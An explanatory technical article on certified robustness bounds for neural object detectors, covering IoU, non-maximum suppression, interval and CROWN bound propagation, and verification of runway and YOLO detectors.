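# Certified bounds on the perturbations that make neural object detectors fail, and why they are computed offline

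## What a certified bound on a detector's robustness says

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score and a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Engineers want to use detectors in cars, trains, aircraft and robots, where missing an object can kill people. A change to the image that no person would notice can make a detector miss an object, shift its box or change its label. Researchers found this weakness first in image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and later in detectors.

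Attacking a detector can reveal changes to an image that make the detector fail, but if one attack finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Certification computes, for one image and one detector, a size of change below which no failure exists or, in weaker versions, below which failures are rare. It is easy to read too much into this bound, because its meaning depends on what counts as a failure, how the change is measured and what kind of guarantee the method provides.

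### From image to final boxes

Much of the work on certifying detectors uses the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes YOLO's central idea as treating detection as one regression problem, so that a single run of the network computes box coordinates and class probabilities directly from the pixels, over a grid across the image. *TrackFlood* (2026), a study of attacks that slow down object trackers, reports that a current YOLO network evaluates about 8,400 positions for an input of 640 by 640 pixels. Every position yields a candidate box, whether or not an object is there.

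Each candidate is a row of numbers. In the notation of *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the row contains the box's centre (x, y), its width and height (w, h), a confidence score c, and one probability for each class the detector can assign. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

Everything after this point relies on the intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well two boxes coincide. It is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the offset is 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33, even though half of each box still overlaps the other.

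Two clean-up steps cut the thousands of candidates down to a handful. First the detector discards every box whose score lies below a threshold; Liu and colleagues use 0.25. Then comes non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicates, since a single car usually sets off many neighbouring candidates at once. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes of the same class whose IoU with it reaches a second threshold (0.45 for Liu and colleagues), and repeats this on whatever remains. For a proof it helps to describe the result and forget the procedure, and Liu and colleagues do so with three rules:

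- Every surviving box has a score at or above the threshold.
- For every box that passed the threshold and still got deleted, there is a surviving box of the same class with at least the same score and an IoU of at least 0.45 with it.
- No two surviving boxes of the same class have an IoU of 0.45 or more.

Some newer detectors skip NMS. By default, YOLO26 outputs at most 300 detections per image with duplicates already removed, though it keeps a second output that uses conventional NMS (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). Liu and colleagues' certificates, for YOLOv3 to YOLO11, cover detectors that use NMS.

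The last step, matching, happens only during evaluation. It compares the detector's final boxes with the true boxes that a person drew around the objects beforehand. A final box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold τ, commonly 0.5 and sometimes 0.7.

### What counts as a misdetection

A proof needs a more precise definition of failure than "misdetection", which can mean any wrong result. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) write three failures as logical formulas in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*. Let G₁, …, G_m be the true boxes in an image and D₁, …, D_n the detector's boxes.

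- A missed object: n < m, or some G_i has an IoU below τ with every D_j.
- A wrong class: n < m, or for some G_i no D_j both overlaps it well enough and carries its class. A missed object is a special case of this.
- A false detection: n > m, or some D_j matches no G_i in both position and class.

Elboher and colleagues use "misdetection" more narrowly, for a missed object only. A badly placed box can satisfy all three formulas at once, because the true object then has no match, which satisfies the first two, and the stray box has no object, which satisfies the third. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) test their detector against vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication attacks, which are attackers' names for much the same list.

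The failure that matters most for collisions is object disappearance. Liu and colleagues define it for a single true box and for a set C of altered images. The object disappears if some image x in C satisfies

max over final boxes of [ IoU(box, true box) × 1(same class) ] < τ,

where 1(same class) equals 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise, and where the maximum over an empty list counts as 0. The name suggests an empty patch of road, but the formula is broader than that. An object also "disappears" when its box is still there under the wrong label, or when the box has slid too far. The box that sat 20 pixels off, with an IoU of 0.67, is a detection at τ = 0.5 and a disappearance at τ = 0.7. Two certificates with different τ are therefore certificates of different things.

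### Which changes a certificate covers

A certificate holds over a perturbation set, the set of all altered inputs it covers. This is usually a ball around the original image x₀, containing every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. Here ε is the radius, and the double bars denote a norm, which combines many small differences into one number.

The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lets every value in the image change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball limits the combined size of the changes, which can be spread across the image or concentrated in one place. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. Networks commonly take these values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of one grey level is 1/255.

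The same radius ε allows very different changes in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 values, and the square root of that is 960. If every value changes by the same amount a, the ℓ2 size of the change is therefore 960a. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.36 with a method called median smoothing. That radius allows an even change of 0.36/960 = 0.000375 per value, about a tenth of a grey level. A change of one grey level, 1/255, in every value has an ℓ2 size of 960/255 = 3.76, about ten times that radius. But the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.36 also contains images that the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 excludes, such as those in which one colour value changes by about 92 grey levels and the rest stay the same.

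A certificate in one norm implies a much weaker one in the other. On this image size, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.36 gives an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.000375, because every image whose values each change by at most that much lies inside the ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ certificate of 1/255 gives an ℓ2 certificate of only 1/255, or 0.0039. Because the norms differ, the ratio of 0.36 to 1/255 does not show that the first detector is ninety times as robust as the second.

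### The bracket between a proof and an attack

For a given image, object and norm there is a smallest perturbation that does the damage. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define it for any kind of wrong output; with object disappearance put in, it reads

ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε makes the object disappear }.

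The infimum ε* is in effect the size of the smallest perturbation that erases the object. Computing it exactly is out of reach for a large network. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero, the exact problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows. People therefore bound ε* from below and above. A certificate at radius r proves that no perturbation within that radius erases the object, so ε* ≥ r. An attack that erases the object with a perturbation of size s shows that ε* ≤ s. A failed attack establishes nothing, as *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out.

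The balls are nested, so a proof at one radius covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius also applies at all larger ones. A search can therefore keep a bracket of radii and repeatedly test one inside it, raising the lower end after a proof and lowering the upper end after a counterexample. The following invented run is for one pedestrian in one image, with radii in the ℓ∞ norm, measured in grey levels.

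| Radius tried | Certifier | Attack | Bracket for ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | not run | pedestrian disappears | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | no proof | disappears, largest change 3.6 | 0 to 3.6 |
| 1 | proof | not needed | 1 to 3.6 |
| 2 | runs out of time | finds nothing | 1 to 3.6 |
| 1.5 | proof | not needed | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| 2.5 | runs out of time | disappears, largest change 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

The certified bound is 1.5, meaning that no change of up to 1.5 levels per colour value makes the detector miss the pedestrian. At least one change of up to 2.5 levels, found by an attack, does. It is unknown whether any change of up to 2 levels does. The bound does not imply that the detector fails at 1.6 levels, and the attack does not show that most changes of up to 2.5 levels cause a miss.

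Even for small classifiers, the search often runs out of time before the bracket closes. Elsaleh and colleagues ran a binary search of this kind on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with a small fully connected network and a target gap of 0.001. A standard verifier settled 160 of them before the time limit, and their improved version, which reuses dead ends from earlier queries, settled 185. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a search from both sides with an hour for each query. Many queries still ran out of time, especially in the region where answers change from "proved" to "violated", as one would expect, since the queries there are the hardest. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured the remaining gap for digit classifiers with normal or adversarial training. The certified lower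 bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from attacks. One cannot tell from such a gap alone whether the proof is too conservative or the attack too weak.

Very close to ε*, a proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many proofs assume exact real numbers while the network rounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the yearly competition for verification tools, changed its rules for this reason, as they report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They now recompute every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer refutes another tool's proof. They concede that numerical details can still change the result in borderline cases.

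For detectors, the upper end of the bracket is the easier one to get. Lébé and colleagues ran vanishing attacks on a standard detector, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector. On everyday photographs at 300 by 300 pixels, attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 (about 1.5 grey levels per value if spread evenly) lowered its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, from 78.7 to 2.2. On street scenes at 1024 by 1024 pixels, a budget of 1.0 (roughly a seventh of a grey level per value) was enough to lower it from 79.8 to 32.7. These averages over a test set don't give ε* for any one pedestrian, but they do imply that ε* lies below those budgets for a great many objects.

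The lower and upper bounds of a bracket have to apply to the same network, norm and failure. This is easy to get wrong, because some certificates apply to a different network from the one an attacker would face.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A formal certificate covers every perturbation in the set and the network exactly as it will run. In Elboher and colleagues' terms, it proves that no input satisfying the input constraints produces a forbidden output. A method is sound if it never declares a detection safe when some input in the set breaks it. A sound method can still fail to prove that a safe detection is safe, so "no proof" may mean that the detection is fragile or only that the method's estimates were too coarse. Most people take "certified" to mean a formal certificate, but so far these exist only for small or simplified detectors.

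A smoothing certificate also covers every perturbation in the set, but it applies to an altered detector. Median smoothing runs the original detector on many noisy copies of the image and reports the median result, which changes less than a single result does when the image is perturbed. The certificate bounds that median. Because the median over all possible noise can't be computed exactly, Chiang and colleagues estimate it from 2,000 noisy copies per image and choose limits that each hold with 99.999% confidence. This confidence refers to the estimate, not to the share of perturbations that are harmless. The certificate doesn't cover the original detector, so a manufacturer that ships that version to avoid 1,999 extra runs per image has no certificate for its product.

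The third kind gives up "every". A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee says that if one draws perturbations at random from a stated distribution over the set, then

P(object still detected) ≥ 1 − α, with confidence at least 1 − β.

Here α is the share of perturbations that may do harm, and β is the risk that the random test draws misled the tester. Liu and colleagues reach 98% on both counts, for full-size YOLO networks as they stand. (They also describe a variant that analyses the network's inner workings and does without β, but it does not scale to large networks.)

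A PAC guarantee does not give a lower bound on ε*. Suppose that in the invented example somebody samples at a radius of 3 grey levels and finds that at least 98% of changes are harmless. That result is consistent with the successful attack at 2.5. Random noise changes each of several hundred thousand values independently, and the effects mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. A PAC guarantee therefore offers little assurance against an attacker, but it may be the right guarantee for sensor noise if the sampled distribution resembles what the sensor produces. Liu and colleagues name the reliance on an assumed distribution as a limitation.

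### Why detection is harder to certify than classification

Certifying a classifier means showing that one score stays above all the others, and a classifier of handwritten digits has only ten scores. A detector has many more outputs. The YOLO benchmark in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), is a deliberately shrunken network for images of 52 by 52 pixels, yet it produces 845 candidate boxes and 21,125 output numbers. The property to be verified covers only these raw outputs, not the later processing steps. Liu and colleagues estimate that for a full-size detector with inputs of 640 by 640 pixels, even basic bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, would need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

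Box coordinates have to be certified differently from class labels, because they always move a little under perturbation, even when the label stays the same. One has to work out whether the four small shifts together are too much. Chiang and colleagues do this by checking the 16 boxes that combine the lowest and highest possible value of each edge. If a prediction exactly matches a true box of 100 by 100 pixels, and each edge is certified to move by at most 10 pixels, the worst of the 16 boxes is 80 by 80, with an IoU of 0.64. At 15 pixels, the worst is 70 by 70, with an IoU of 0.49, so the prediction can no longer be certified at τ = 0.5.

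NMS makes certification harder because whether a good box survives depends on its neighbours. Suppose a good candidate has an IoU of 0.85 with the true box and a score of 0.80. A second candidate of the same class has an IoU of 0.55 with the true box, an IoU of 0.65 with the good candidate, and a score of 0.78. NMS keeps the good candidate and deletes the second. If a perturbation changes their scores to 0.77 and 0.79 respectively, without moving either box, NMS keeps the second candidate and deletes the good one, and the detector misses the object at τ = 0.7. Checking the good box alone would not reveal this failure, so a proof must also rule out every rival that could outscore that box, overlap it and match the true box badly.

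The NMS check of Liu and colleagues can also be too strict, failing to certify a detection that is in fact safe. An object counts as detected if any box matches it, and the matching box may differ from one altered image to the next. The check looks for a single candidate that gives a correct detection across the whole range of outputs, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Tracking every possible change of box would be tighter but, with thousands of candidates, would take far more computation.

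These obstacles also block a method that works for classifiers. A classifier can be built so that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input (a Lipschitz constraint), and the gap between its top two scores then gives a certified radius. In 2026, Lébé and colleagues built a detector with this kind of constraint, but they left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained and measured robustness only with attacks. They say such guarantees are hard to obtain for detectors because of IoU matching, NMS and box regression.

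## Interval bounds for runway detectors

Some of these obstacles disappear if the task is narrow enough. In camera images from an aircraft approaching an airport with a single runway, a detector has one object to find and one class to assign, so it can't choose a wrong label or confuse neighbouring objects. Verification then only has to prove that the four edges of the box can't move too far. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) chose this task in *Verification for Object Detection* for a method they later presented as VerifIoU at the 2025 Digital Avionics Systems Conference.

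### The landing task and its images

The group, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, has in mind a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image, using a two-stage design proposed by the company Daedalean. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. A second network then processes only the part of the image around that box to find the runway's four corners, so a badly placed box gives it the wrong part of the image.

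The property to prove is that, for every image in the perturbation set, the detector's highest-scoring box has an IoU of at least t with the true box. Cohen and colleagues use t = 0.5. They also assume that the perturbation does not move the true box, which is reasonable for noise and lighting changes but fails when the camera moves.

The images come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset built for this task. Real photographs of runways from the approach path are scarce, and much of the work relies on synthetic views. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) names this scarcity as one of the main difficulties in the field. Cohen and colleagues selected 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (about 600 metres to 2 kilometres), and shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels. The true boxes have sizes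 of 70 to 706 pixels, which must be areas because the images are only 256 pixels wide. Even the largest runway therefore fills about 1% of the image.

### Pushing a range through a layer

VerifIoU first computes how far each edge of the predicted box can move, then uses those limits to bound the IoU.

The simplest tool for the first step is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range and computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before. Write the input ranges of a layer as a list of centres μ and a list of half-widths r, so that input i lies between μᵢ − rᵢ and μᵢ + rᵢ. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Its outputs then lie in ranges with

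centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| is the table W with all minus signs removed. A negative weight turns a rise in the input into a fall in the output, but the range stays just as wide, so the signs don't matter for the half-width. Convolutional layers are linear too and follow the same rule. A ReLU unit never decreases when its input rises, so one simply applies it to both ends of the range. All this takes about two forward passes' worth of arithmetic, one for the centres and one for the half-widths.

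The resulting ranges are sound but often far too wide. Suppose two pixels each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit adds them, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Another subtracts the second pixel from the first, which gives −0.2 to 0.2, or 0 to 0.2 after the ReLU. If a unit in the next layer adds these two results, IBP returns a range of 0.8 to 1.4, but the real maximum is 1.2. The first unit reaches 1.2 only when both pixels are 0.6, and then the second unit outputs 0. IBP does not track this dependence between units, and the resulting error compounds over many layers.

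CROWN gives tighter bounds than plain ranges by bounding each output above and below with linear functions of the input. This preserves part of the output's dependence on the input but takes more computation. A hybrid, CROWN-IBP, uses plain ranges for the middle layers and linear functions only for the final output. Cohen and colleagues tried all three methods with an existing tool, Auto-LiRPA.

### From moving edges to a bound on the IoU

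The first step gives a range for each edge of the predicted box. Suppose the true box has its lower left corner at (10, 10) and its upper right corner at (50, 50), and the detector predicts exactly this box on the clean image. If the first step shows that each of the predicted box's four coordinates can move by at most 2 pixels, how low can the IoU go?

One way to bound the IoU is to treat its formula as a few more network layers and propagate intervals through every operation in it. Cohen and colleagues call this the "vanilla" extension and use it as their baseline.

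1. The predicted box is between 36 by 36 and 44 by 44 pixels, so its area lies between 1,296 and 1,936.
2. The overlap with the true box is between 36 by 36 and 40 by 40 pixels, so its area lies between 1,296 and 1,600.
3. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the overlap. The largest value this allows is 1,600 + 1,936 − 1,296 = 2,240.
4. The lower bound on the IoU is the smallest overlap divided by the largest union: 1,296/2,240 = 0.58.

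Step 3 follows the paper's rule for subtracting ranges, which pairs the largest first term with the smallest second term. (The paper's closing formula for the ratio seems to contain a misprint, with plus signs in the denominator where the overlap should be subtracted. Taken literally, it would put the IoU in this example between 0.25 and 0.38, although the unperturbed box has an IoU of 1.)

The bound of 0.58 is sound, but no possible box reaches it. An overlap of 1,296 requires all four edges to move inwards by 2 pixels, while a predicted area of 1,936 requires all four to move outwards. This is the same mistake as in the example with two pixels.

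The main contribution of Cohen and colleagues is to bound the whole IoU function at once. They work out its partial derivatives and show that, wherever the other three edges are, the IoU rises as an edge approaches its true position and falls as the edge moves away on either side. The IoU is therefore highest when each edge is as close to its true position as its range allows. It is lowest at one of the 16 boxes that have each edge at an end of its range, so only those need checking. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the lower bound is 0. In the example, the worst of the 16 boxes has all edges moved inwards and an IoU of 1,296/1,600 = 0.81. The exact bound therefore certifies the detection at a threshold of 0.7, but the operation-by-operation bound doesn't.

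The exact bound also tolerates more movement. For this box and a threshold of 0.5, the baseline can certify the detection as long as no edge moves by more than about 2.6 pixels, while the exact bound raises that limit to about 5.9 pixels. The neural network is the same in both cases, so the extra tolerance comes entirely from better arithmetic in the last step.

### How many runways passed

The LARD network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It outputs four numbers, the coordinates of one box. A second, similar network locates handwritten digits placed at random on a black background.

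Cohen and colleagues consider three perturbations. Their "white noise" is the full ℓ∞ ball, so it includes the worst pattern an attacker could choose as well as random noise. Brightness adds the same amount to every pixel value, and contrast multiplies every value by the same factor. The stated contrast sizes are presumably departures from a factor of 1. The table gives the share of runway images certified at t = 0.5, with CROWN as the first step.

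| Perturbation | Size | Operation by operation | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

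The percentages for noise and brightness are all multiples of 1/36, so four of the 40 images seem to be missing, perhaps because the network misplaced those runways even before any perturbation. The contrast figures fit a set of 97 images, so comparing them closely with the other rows is risky.

The exact bound helps, but the noise it can handle is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, white noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. At a fifth of a grey level, the certified share falls to 27.8%. The bound can handle larger changes in brightness, with two thirds of the images certified at 0.008, or two grey levels. This is because the set of possible brightness changes is much smaller. A single number describes a brightness change, whereas noise can change each of the 196,608 colour values separately.

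The first step has to preserve that advantage, but plain ranges don't. Once IBP has given each pixel its own range, it treats a shift in brightness the same as noise of equal size. On the digit network, at a size of 0.0004, CROWN-IBP with the exact IoU bound certifies 35.0% of the digits against brightness and 35.9% against noise. Full CROWN certifies 100% against brightness and 66.6% against noise.

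Cohen and colleagues couldn't certify any boxes on either dataset when they used plain IBP for the first step, whichever IoU bound they used. The 2024 paper calls the method "IBP IoU", but only its second step succeeds with intervals alone. That step involves only four coordinates and one known formula, so intervals can give an exact answer. On a 20-core machine, the exact bound took longer to compute than the baseline, but the time was negligible compared with running the first step with CROWN or CROWN-IBP.

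### Distance, and the second stage

The bound varies along the approach, which the certified share doesn't show. Cohen and colleagues computed the bound for a series of images with a brightness change of 0.002, or half a grey level. It was worst when the aircraft was far away, with a guaranteed IoU of only 0.34 in one image. They interpret this as a flaw in the network, but the bound alone doesn't prove that, because the ranges from CROWN may be too wide.

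Geometry may be part of the explanation. If the runway boxes were square, each edge of the largest (706 pixels in area) could move about 3.9 pixels before the exact bound fell below 0.5, and each edge of the smallest (70 pixels) could move about 1.2. A network whose predicted box edges shifted equally at all distances would therefore fail first on distant runways. Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance to expect a stable detection, and with which threshold.

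The choice of threshold matters for the second network, which looks for the runway's corners in the cropped image. At an IoU of 0.5, the worst box can lie entirely inside the true one and cover half its area, with the corners outside. The detection still counts as correct, but unless the system adds a margin before cropping, the cropped image won't contain the corners.

Cohen and colleagues also combine their results with an earlier verification of a corner-finding network by Kouvaros and colleagues. For white noise, the detector passes on all images up to 0.0002, but the corner network only up to 0.00000001. Their combined figure is the smaller of the two, so the whole system is certified against practically no noise. They call the combination naive, and even this figure needs a further assumption, because a perturbation that moves the box also changes the crop that the corner network receives.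 A proof for the whole system would have to cover every crop the detector might produce.

### Detectors with many candidate boxes

Unlike a network that outputs four coordinates, YOLO produces thousands of candidate boxes. It starts from preset boxes, called anchors, and predicts how far to move and stretch each one rather than predicting edges directly. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extends interval bounds on the IoU to detectors of this type.

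Their method starts from the fact that converting ranges for a box's centre and size into ranges for its edges loses information. Suppose the true box again runs from 10 to 50 in both directions. The first step bounds the predicted box's centre between 28 and 32 and its width between 36 and 44, with the same ranges vertically. Converting these ranges puts the left edge between 6 and 14 and the right edge between 46 and 54. The edge ranges allow a box from 14 to 46, only 32 pixels wide, so the exact bound of Cohen and colleagues, applied to the edges, gives 32²/40² = 0.64. But the original ranges allow no box narrower than 36 pixels, and the true worst case is 36²/40² = 0.81.

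Brückner and colleagues avoid the loss by keeping the limits on centre and width as constraints while searching over the edges. The IoU can then reach its extremes only where two constraints meet, where a constraint crosses an edge of the true box, or at the true box itself. This gives 13 points horizontally and 13 vertically, so there are 169 combinations to check, regardless of the network's size.

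They also have to allow for perturbations that change which candidate box scores highest. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the best candidate is always the same one. Suppose the score of box A lies between 0.6 and 0.9, that of box B between 0.7 and 0.8, and that of box C between 0.2 and 0.5. Box B always scores at least 0.7, so C can never score highest, but A and B both can. The method certifies the image only if every box that could score highest has the right class, a high enough score and a sufficient IoU.

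Brückner and colleagues cover only part of what non-maximum suppression (NMS) does. For images with one object, they assume that the clean-up steps return only the highest-scoring box, which is how the detectors they test work. Because the system outputs only one box, it can't report a second one where there is no runway. They leave images with several objects, where NMS decides which boxes to keep, to future work. Cohen and colleagues leave all of NMS to future work.

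Within these limits, the networks are much larger than before. One is an SSD detector with 11.3 million parameters, and another is a small version of YOLOv3 with 8.7 million. Both were trained on LARD images of at most 128 by 128 pixels. To keep the proofs manageable, Brückner and colleagues replaced max pooling, which takes the largest value in a small window, with averaging. They tested each network on 50 images that it got right. When the first bounds were inconclusive, the verifier split the problem into smaller cases and tried again.

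For YOLOv3 at the higher resolution, the verifier certified all 50 images at a brightness setting of 0.1, taking 191 seconds per image on average. At 0.5 it certified 40 and found failures in the other 10, taking nearly ten minutes per image. The SSD network was weaker, with 40 images certified at 0.1 and 9 at 0.3. Almost every query ended in a proof or a counterexample, whereas the searches on small classifiers often ran out of time. A large part of the reason is that the reported tests cover brightness, contrast and motion blur, where again a single number controls the change to the whole image. We can't infer from these tests how the networks would fare against white noise, under which the LARD network of Cohen and colleagues lost most of its certificates at a fifth of a grey level.

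Tighter IoU bounds contributed little to these results. Brückner and colleagues rebuilt the bound of Cohen and colleagues inside the same verifier and found their own ranges more than 50% tighter. Where the older ranges were widest, this cut the number of smaller cases the verifier had to check by over 95%. But each tighter bound took longer to compute, so overall performance was about the same.

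### Training for narrow ranges

All the networks so far had ordinary or nearly ordinary training, and plain IBP fails on such networks. Another approach, called certified training, is to train the network so that its ranges stay narrow.

Certified training works because many different weights give nearly the same answers on clean images but very different output ranges when the pixels can change. For example, one unit might compute 10x₁ − 9x₂ from two neighbouring pixels, while another outputs x₁. On a smooth patch of sky the pixels are equal, so the two outputs are equal too. But if each pixel can change by r, the half-width of the output range is 19r for the first unit and r for the second. Ordinary training does not favour the second unit, but certified training does, because it computes the ranges at every step and penalises the network for the worst result they allow.

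The first unit in the example amplifies the difference between neighbouring pixels ninefold, and a detector may need that amplification to pick out the faint edge of a distant runway. A network with narrow ranges has to give up some of this sensitivity.

Most of the evidence on how certified training affects accuracy on clean images comes from classifiers. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that networks with certified training generally do far worse on clean images than ordinary ones. The original method increases the perturbation radius from zero over hundreds of passes through the training data, while shifting the weight in the training objective from clean accuracy to the certified worst case. Newer methods use a less strict objective. SABR, for example, uses an attack to find a damaging image and passes only a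 small box around it through the network. The ranges computed during training then no longer cover the full perturbation set, so a separate verifier has to supply the proof afterwards.

The best current methods all train with IBP, even though its ranges are looser than CROWN's. Kaulen and colleagues warn against judging a method by a single published result, since every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. When they tuned the methods across this whole trade-off, recent progress looked smaller than in the original papers, especially at larger radii.

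Nirala and Sarkar applied IBP to runway detection with a YOLO network in a 2025 conference paper, *Towards Certified Object Detectors*. Brückner and colleagues describe the method as free of branching, meaning that it doesn't split hard queries into smaller cases. This keeps the computation close to that of a few forward passes, but a certificate then depends on the network's ranges already being narrow. Brückner and colleagues also class the detector as a toy model and say that the approach doesn't scale to realistic SSD or YOLO networks, which have anchors and outputs at several scales.

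It is hard to say in general how much clean accuracy a runway detector must lose. The constrained SSD detector of Lébé and colleagues largely kept its clean performance on LARD while becoming more robust to attacks, but they found the everyday photographs in Pascal VOC particularly challenging. This kind of restriction may reduce accuracy less on a narrow task, though their detector limits sensitivity by a different method and has no certificates.

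The IoU certificates above exclude camera movement, which looks much harder to certify against. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests a network trained on LARD, without a robustness objective, to decide only whether a runway is visible. The verifier certified 16% of the test images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of one degree.

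## Posing misdetection to general-purpose verifiers

Cohen and colleagues, and later Brückner and colleagues, wrote special code to bound the IoU. Elboher and colleagues instead extended the detector so that an unmodified verifier built for image classifiers can check its bounding boxes. If this works, detectors benefit from every improvement in general-purpose verifiers, which many groups develop and compare each year.

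### Writing the overlap as extra layers

A general-purpose verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the network's outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every allowed input, or to find an input for which it fails. For a classifier, the condition only compares scores that the network already computes, but for a detector the condition is IoU > τ, and no unit in the network computes an IoU.

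Elboher and colleagues therefore append layers that do the calculation. Let (x_g, y_g) be the top left corner of the true box, and w_g and h_g its width and height. The same letters with the subscript d describe the predicted box. The added layers compute, in this order:

1. The left and right edges of the overlap, max(x_g, x_d) and min(x_g + w_g, x_d + w_d), and its top and bottom edges in the same way.
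2. The width and height of the overlap, which are the distances between these edges, or 0 if the boxes don't meet.
3. The area of the overlap, A_I, which is its width times its height.
4. The area of the union, A_U = w_g·h_g + w_d·h_d − A_I.
5. A single number, z = A_I − τ·A_U.

Most verifiers don't support division, so they can't compute the IoU directly as A_I / A_U. But since A_U is positive, the IoU exceeds τ exactly when z is positive, so the verifier only has to check the sign of z. For example, if a true box runs from 10 to 50 in both directions and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 30 × 40 = 1,200 and the union is 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection counts at τ = 0.5, where z is 1,200 − 1,000 = 200, but not at τ = 0.7, where z is 1,200 − 1,400 = −200.

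A verifier for ReLU networks can handle most of these steps, because maximums and minimums can be written with ReLU, as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The areas are harder because the predicted box's width and height both change with the image, so the verifier must also bound their product. Elboher and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which can handle many functions besides ReLU. They describe their condition as linear, which is true of the last step, where τ is a fixed number, but not of the areas.

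### A second query for the label

Elboher and colleagues consider only images with one true box and one predicted box. A missed object and a false detection are then the same event, so one query covers both. A wrong label needs a second query, which checks whether the correct class always has the highest score, as in ordinary classifier verification.

Checking the box and the label separately gives the same answer as checking them together, because if the box fits on every allowed image and the label is right on every allowed image, both are right on all of them. The procedure runs the two queries with the same time limit. If neither finds a failure and at least one is unresolved, it doubles the limit and tries again.

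This shortcut works only when there is one box. With several boxes, a correct detection needs a single box with both a good position and the right label, so it isn't enough to know that one box always fits and a different one always has the right label. Elboher and colleagues leave images with several objects to future work because their formulas omit the clean-up steps that such images require.

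### Straight lines around a ReLU

α,β-CROWN came first in the verification competition, VNN-COMP, in both 2025 and 2026. It goes through three stages, from cheap to expensive. It begins with an attack, because a single bad image settles the query. If the attack finds nothing, the tool computes bounds on the output, which may already be enough for a proof. Only if they are not does it start to split the query into cases.

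The bounds are linear functions of the input, as in CROWN. They lose precision only at uncertain ReLU units, whose input can have either sign, because a unit whose input always has the same sign is itself linear.

Suppose the input v of an uncertain unit lies between −1 and 3. The unit's graph is flat up to v = 0 and then rises to 3. The straight line joining the graph's ends, 0.75(v + 1), is never below the graph, so it is a valid upper bound. Its error is largest at v = 0, where the line gives 0.75 and the unit outputs 0. For the lower bound, any line αv with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. With α = 0 the bound is exact for negative v but 3 too low at v = 3, while with α = 1 it is exact for positive v but 1 too low at v = −1. The better choice depends on the rest of the network. α,β-CROWN, whose α refers to these slopes, adjusts them for all uncertain units together by gradient ascent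 to make the final bound as tight as possible.

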